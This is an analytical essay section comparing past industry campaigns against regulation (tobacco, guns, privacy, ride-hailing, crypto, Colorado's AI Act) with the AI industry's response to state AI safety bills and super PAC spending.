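Tobacco companies pioneered the use of preemption against local rules in the 1960s and 1970s, according to The Trace (2018), a news site that covers gun violence. Under preemption, a state law stopped cities from restricting smoking more than the state did. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the industry's trade association, said in 1995, "We could never win at the local level." He said the companies' first priority was to move the whole subject to the federal level or, if that failed, to the states. Another spokesman said that there were 95,000 local governments and that the industry's resources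 were limited. Both remarks appear in *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (2017), a collection by Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, which opposes the industry.

Tobacco companies usually reacted to a specific threat. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) reports that the industry and its allies often introduced preemption bills soon after a state's first cities had passed or considered smoking rules. In public, the industry mostly let other organizations argue for a "level playing field" and warn about harm to restaurants and bars. AI investors later gave startups a similar role, though founders had more reasons of their own to object.

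At the end of 2001, 18 states blocked local smoking rules in at least one major setting. Ten years later only 12 did, after several states repealed their laws. In 2001, states that blocked local rules had an average of 35 local smoking ordinances and other states had 81, but the number varied so much from state to state that the difference could be due to chance.

The campaign against local gun laws began after Morton Grove, a suburb of Chicago, banned handguns in 1981. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which represents gun owners rather than manufacturers, then asked state legislatures to stop other towns from doing the same. According to *The Firearm Preemption Phenomenon*, a law review article, the number of states that limited local gun laws rose from seven to more than forty in about 25 years. The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, agrees that bans like Morton Grove's started the movement,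 and its *Preemption Protects Gun Owners* (2018) warns that without preemption gun owners would face a "patchwork" of local laws.

National gun control groups had little to do with this. They were concentrating on Congress and, according to the law review article, made no serious attempt to build on local bans. One law that looked likely to spread was therefore enough to provoke a national counter-campaign, even without a national movement behind it. Colorado's AI Act could have had the same effect on the AI industry.

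Gun makers also won protection from lawsuits. New Orleans sued them in 1998 over the costs of gun violence, and more than 30 lawsuits by cities followed, according to Annenberg Classroom's *New Orleans Files Suit Against Gun Makers*. By the time President Bush signed a federal law against such suits in October 2005, 33 states had passed their own, by the NRA's count in NRA-ILA's *Ignoring The Law* (2005). The federal law generally protects manufacturers and dealers when someone else uses their guns to commit a crime, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz made a similar objection to SB 1047, that developers should not be held responsible for crimes other people commit with their models.

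*The Real State Takeover* (Yeoman, 1997) argues that the tobacco and gun lobbies relied on preemption because activists kept beating them locally, not because they were unusually powerful in the state capitals. Activists had therefore provoked both lobbies. The two cases show how an industry responds to whoever regulates it, but they cannot show that the AI industry would have organized if nobody had tried to regulate it.

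### The federal privacy law that never came

The closest precedent for the push to override state AI laws is the 2018 effort to override California's consumer privacy law, which involved some of the same companies. California passed the law in June. By August, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were lobbying for a federal law that would displace it, according to Associations Now (2018). In September, two trade groups, the Internet Association and BSA, published proposals that included preemption, Insurance Journal (2018) reported. The Internet Association's members included Google and Facebook, and BSA represented Microsoft and Oracle.

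A year later, 51 chief executives asked Congress for a federal privacy law in an open letter sent on behalf of the Business Roundtable, according to Mintz's *Tech CEOs to Congress* (2019). The Internet Association was also trying to weaken California's law. It spent nearly $176,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in one quarter and failed, according to EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the effort.

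Alvarez noted in November 2025 that the country still had no comprehensive federal privacy law. By March 2026, about 20 states had privacy laws of their own, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026).

Large technology companies thus asked Congress to override a state within about two months of a single unwelcome law. They would almost certainly have asked for the same on AI after Colorado passed its act in 2024. They also had a reason to act sooner the second time, because they had seen the number of state privacy laws grow from one to 20. Representative Obernolte made this connection in May 2025, when he defended the moratorium by complaining about state privacy laws.

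Unlike the moratorium, the privacy proposals offered people some protection in return for blocking state laws. BSA's plan would have required companies to get people's express consent before using sensitive data, which was stricter than California's law. The industry was in a weaker position in 2018 and could hardly have asked for no rules at all, because the public had just learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained information on millions of Facebook users without their permission. In 2025 the companies had closer allies in the White House, which explains their bolder request at least as well as anger at safety advocates does.

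### Ride-hailing and Proposition 22

In 2018 California's Supreme Court made it harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, and the legislature followed with a law, AB 5, in 2019. Uber and Lyft tried and failed to get an exemption. They then threatened to take the matter to voters unless they could negotiate another deal, according to KQED's *Court Upholds Prop 22 in Big Win for Gig Firms*.

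There was no deal, and the companies carried out their threat. KQED's *California Supreme Court Upholds Keeping Gig Drivers as Independent Contractors* reports that Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and others spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, which kept their drivers as contractors. Unions spent about $20 million, according to PBS's *Uber, Lyft spend big, win in California vote about drivers*. The measure passed in November 2020 with a certified 58.63 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California App Based Drivers Regulations Initiative (2020)*. The state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

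The companies spent more than five times as much on this one state vote as Leading the Future spent on all its federal races in 2026. This shows that technology companies can spend heavily on an election without being in a dispute with effective altruists.

But Proposition 22 was a better use of money than a super PAC, because a ballot measure changes the law directly, while a super PAC can only try to influence the people who write it. AB 5 also threatened the basis of the companies' business. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish documents and report incidents, which is not a comparable threat. If the donors to Leading the Future were acting only on their business interests, they must have been worried about the laws that might come next.

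### What follows from crypto

Crypto is the most useful comparison for the AI super PACs because several of the same people were involved in both, including Andreessen Horowitz's founders as donors and Josh Vlasto as a strategist. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had worked on Coinbase's politics and led Airbnb's policy team. According to Transformer, someone who worked with him at Airbnb said "the goal was intimidation".

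By the end of 2024 these people had a working method and experienced staff, and many politicians already feared them, so setting up a second network for AI was much easier than setting up the first. After publishing a report on crypto's election spending in August 2024, Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The New York Times that other industries would try to copy the strategy.

Safety advocates had not caused the crypto campaign. Its donors were angry at regulators and at senators such as Sherrod Brown and Elizabeth Warren. The crypto industry also remained the larger spender. White counts $170 million from its super PACs in the 2026 midterms, more than twice what AI super PACs on all sides spent. (About $64 million of it went to keep Brown out of the Senate, and he won.)

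The precedent does not explain all of Leading the Future's money. Greg Brockman and his wife, who gave almost a third of it, had not been among Fairshake's main donors. Andreessen Horowitz had learned from crypto how to fight regulation, but it still had to decide that AI laws were a serious enough threat to fight, and SB 1047 contributed to that decision.

### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado comes closest to a controlled test. Its legislature passed the AI Act, SB 205, in May 2024, while California's was considering SB 1047. The act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Its main defenders were consumer, labor and civil liberties groups. In 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Reports, the state's labor federation and Towards Justice issued a joint brief, according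 to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*. Catastrophic-risk advocates were not prominent in the fight.

The opponents nevertheless used the startup argument from the beginning. The Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Governor Jared Polis asking for a veto and warning that the bill could put small businesses at a disadvantage to large corporations, according to The Gazette's *Organizations urge Colorado governor to veto AI bill*. On May 24, after Polis had signed the bill, 16 organizations told him that it would harm "AI startups". Their letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), came six weeks before Andreessen Horowitz's "Little Tech Agenda". Three of the signatories, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, were also opposing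 SB 1047.

The 16 organizations also complained about a patchwork. Legislators in Colorado and Connecticut had tried to pass the same bill in both states so that companies would not face two different laws. The organizations called this "a valiant attempt", but objected that the process had been confusing and argued that Colorado was at a "unique disadvantage" because Connecticut's bill had failed. A group that raises the patchwork argument even against legislators who are coordinating their bills probably has other reasons for its opposition.

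In early June, about 200 technology executives and venture capitalists joined the opposition and protested to state officials, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). They included Brad Feld and David Cohen, who had founded the startup program Techstars with Polis. Dan Caruso, another signatory, said he had heard of the bill only after it became law. Founders in California soon made the same complaint about SB 1047. The Colorado protest came at least a week before Y Combinator published its founders' letter, so safety advocates cannot have been the only people whose bills drew investors into state politics.

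It also worked faster. On June 13, four weeks after the signing, Polis promised to revise the law, as did the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez. They said they would concentrate on developers of high-risk systems instead of small companies that use other firms' software.

The startup argument was better founded in Colorado than in California. A small developer named Wood told Colorado Politics (2024) that the law could penalize his company for bias that came from an open-source model it had built on. He thought the state should regulate major corporations' generative models instead. California's SB 1047 would have done roughly that, though for different reasons.

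The legislature could not agree on a revision in its 2025 regular session, so Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session that August. More than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists for the session, according to an Axios analysis quoted in Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*. *The big winner of the special session* (Bzdek, 2025) attributes all 150 to the technology industry, but health care companies had hired some of them. Wilson's theory would not have predicted so many lobbyists, since the law spread its costs over thousands of businesses. But for many of these organizations, hiring a local lobbyist for one session would have cost much less than running a national campaign.

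The talks failed over liability. Rodriguez proposed making the company that develops an AI system and the company that uses it jointly liable for discrimination, so that a victim could recover the whole loss from either. Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the law, said the big technology companies "do not want any liability" (The Colorado Sun (2025)). Legislators settled for postponing the law from February to June 2026. The opponents of SB 1047 had also cared most about liability, but effective altruists were not behind the Colorado proposal.

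Simon saw the outcome as proof that the law was resilient, since every duty in it had survived. But in May 2026 the legislature replaced the act with a narrower one, SB 189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. According to The Colorado Sun (2026), companies no longer have to explain how their AI systems contribute to a decision, but starting in January 2027 they must tell people that they are using one and let them appeal. The companies did not get everything they wanted, since the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says a company cannot use a contract to make someone else pay for its own discriminatory use of AI.

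The original law therefore never took effect. Lobbying was much of the reason, though a sympathetic governor and, near the end, xAI's lawsuit also helped. This evidence suggests that the industry would have fought costly state AI laws in the name of startups even if SB 1047 had never existed.

The later part of the Colorado fight is a weaker comparison than the first, because by August 2025 investors had gained allies and experience from fighting SB 1047, which may have added to the pressure on Colorado. The letters of May and June 2024 are better evidence, because opponents wrote them before or just as the public campaign in California began.

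### Chatbots and children

The industry and its allies have acted more cautiously on bills to protect children. Technology trade groups opposed AB 1064, a California bill to restrict companion chatbots for minors, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He wrote that it might lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products, and he signed a milder chatbot bill the same day. He had treated frontier safety in much the same way, vetoing SB 1047 and then signing SB 53. The chatbot bills were not about catastrophic risk, so this pattern did not depend on safety advocates.

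In Colorado, Polis vetoed a 2025 bill that would have made large social media companies remove accounts engaged in illegal activity, such as sex trafficking. A separate bill to require age checks for sexually explicit material died after he warned he might veto it, according to Bzdek. Axios' *Colorado governor aligns with Big Tech* (2025) reports that Polis said further rules would stifle innovation and infringe on users' speech and privacy. He had long held such views, so it is hard to tell how much the industry's lobbying influenced him.

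In Washington, supporters of preemption tried to use child safety legislation rather than fight it. In March 2026, the White House and Republican leaders planned to attach preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS. They also considered adding a bill against unauthorized deepfakes to win over Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. The package left out a bipartisan "duty of care" provision that would have made companies directly responsible for harm to children.

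The executive order of December 2025 and the last version of the moratorium both made exceptions for child safety, evidently because politicians thought it too risky to be seen blocking such laws. A catastrophic-risk bill has no grieving parents to speak for it, so it is easier to oppose, no matter who wrote it.

### Where the comparisons break down

These cases differ from the AI fight in what was at stake. A Philip Morris executive wrote in 1994 that people who could not smoke at work or in restaurants would smoke less, so smoking bans threatened the company's sales. SB 53 does not reduce anyone's use of AI. SB 1047 could have kept a model off the market, but no model was yet large enough for the bill to cover. But AI investors expect enormous future profits, and even a small chance of strict regulation could cost them more than their political donations. The stakes could therefore explain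 either a larger or a smaller response than in the other fights.

If safety advocates had provoked the industry in some special way, its reaction might have been unusually fast. It was not.

| Fight | Government action | Response | Time between them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gun laws | Morton Grove bans handguns, 1981 | NRA begins its preemption campaign, 1981 | Less than a year | More than 40 states limit local gun laws |
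| Lawsuits against gun makers | New Orleans sues, 1998 | Federal immunity law, October 2005 | About seven years | Most such suits barred |
| Privacy | California passes its law, June 2018 | Companies lobby for federal preemption, August 2018 | About two months | No federal law |
| Ride-hailing | California passes AB 5, 2019 | Proposition 22, November 2020 | About a year | Drivers remain contractors |
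| AI discrimination | Colorado enacts SB 205, May 2024 | Investors and executives protest, June 2024 | Less than a month | Delayed twice and rewritten |
| Frontier AI safety | SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | Founders' letter, June 2024 | About four months | Vetoed |

Opponents took four months to organize publicly against SB 1047, longer than in the Colorado or privacy fights. The AI industry did move unusually fast from lobbying to election spending, launching a super PAC 18 months after the bill was introduced. The example of crypto, which was fresh in the super PAC donors' minds, probably explains most of that speed.

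Hostility toward campaigners is common in such fights. A 1994 Philip Morris memo called anti-smoking activists "extremists", and the NRA describes the gun control group Everytown as a front for the billionaire Michael Bloomberg. Leading the Future's allies use the same method when they attack effective altruists and their wealthy funders. But opponents in Colorado were much more polite. Caruso said he agreed with the aim of protecting consumers and wanted to help improve the law. If the AI industry had faced only consumer and labor groups, its campaign might have looked more like the one in Colorado, with many lobbyists and little talk of a dangerous ideology.

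Nothing in the other fights resembles OpenAI's 2023 board crisis either, and the comparisons cannot show how much Brockman's removal as chairman influenced his later donations.

The choice of cases is also biased. People remember Proposition 22 and the tobacco lobby because the companies fought so hard, and they forget the rules that companies accepted. States enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, and most are not known for a major fight. The famous cases therefore probably make a large counter-campaign look more inevitable than it was.

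### How much is left for safety advocacy to explain

There is perhaps a 90 percent chance that investors would have applied the startup argument to AI laws even without safety advocacy. Trade associations were using it in Colorado in May 2024, and Garry Tan had picked up the phrase "Little Tech" from antitrust politics. SB 1047 still made the argument more famous than Colorado's law could have, because the bill came from the state where most of the founders live and concerned the technology they were most excited about.

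The push for preemption would have been about as likely without safety advocacy. The industry had asked for the same thing on privacy in 2018, and Colorado's act alone would have given it a reason to ask again. Safety advocacy had more influence on what the push was about. Without that advocacy there would probably have been no SB 53 or RAISE Act, so the White House would have had no reason to stop a similar bill in Utah, and the federal bills of 2026 would have dealt with other subjects.

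The super PACs are the hardest to judge. The answer depends on how likely each donor was to give without safety advocacy, and the table's figures for this are rough guesses. Andreessen and Horowitz get a high figure because they had already funded Fairshake. The Brockmans get a lower one because they had no such record and had personal reasons to resent the safety movement.

| Donors | Gave | Share that would have come anyway (a guess) | Expected without safety advocacy |
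|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz | $50 million | 75 percent | $37.5 million |
| The Brockmans | $25 million | 40 percent | $10 million |
| Others | $5.8 million | 50 percent | $2.9 million |
| Total | $80.8 million | | $50.4 million |

On these guesses, safety advocacy accounts for about $30 million, or 38 percent of the money. If crypto had already made the super PACs nearly inevitable, the first two shares could be 90 and 70 percent, which would reduce advocacy's part to 19 percent. If SB 1047 and the OpenAI crisis were decisive, those shares could be 50 and 20 percent, which would raise advocacy's part to 59 percent.

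Leading the Future, however, spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores mainly because of his safety bill. Without safety advocacy, the network might have saved that money to use against a legislator who had written a law like Colorado's.
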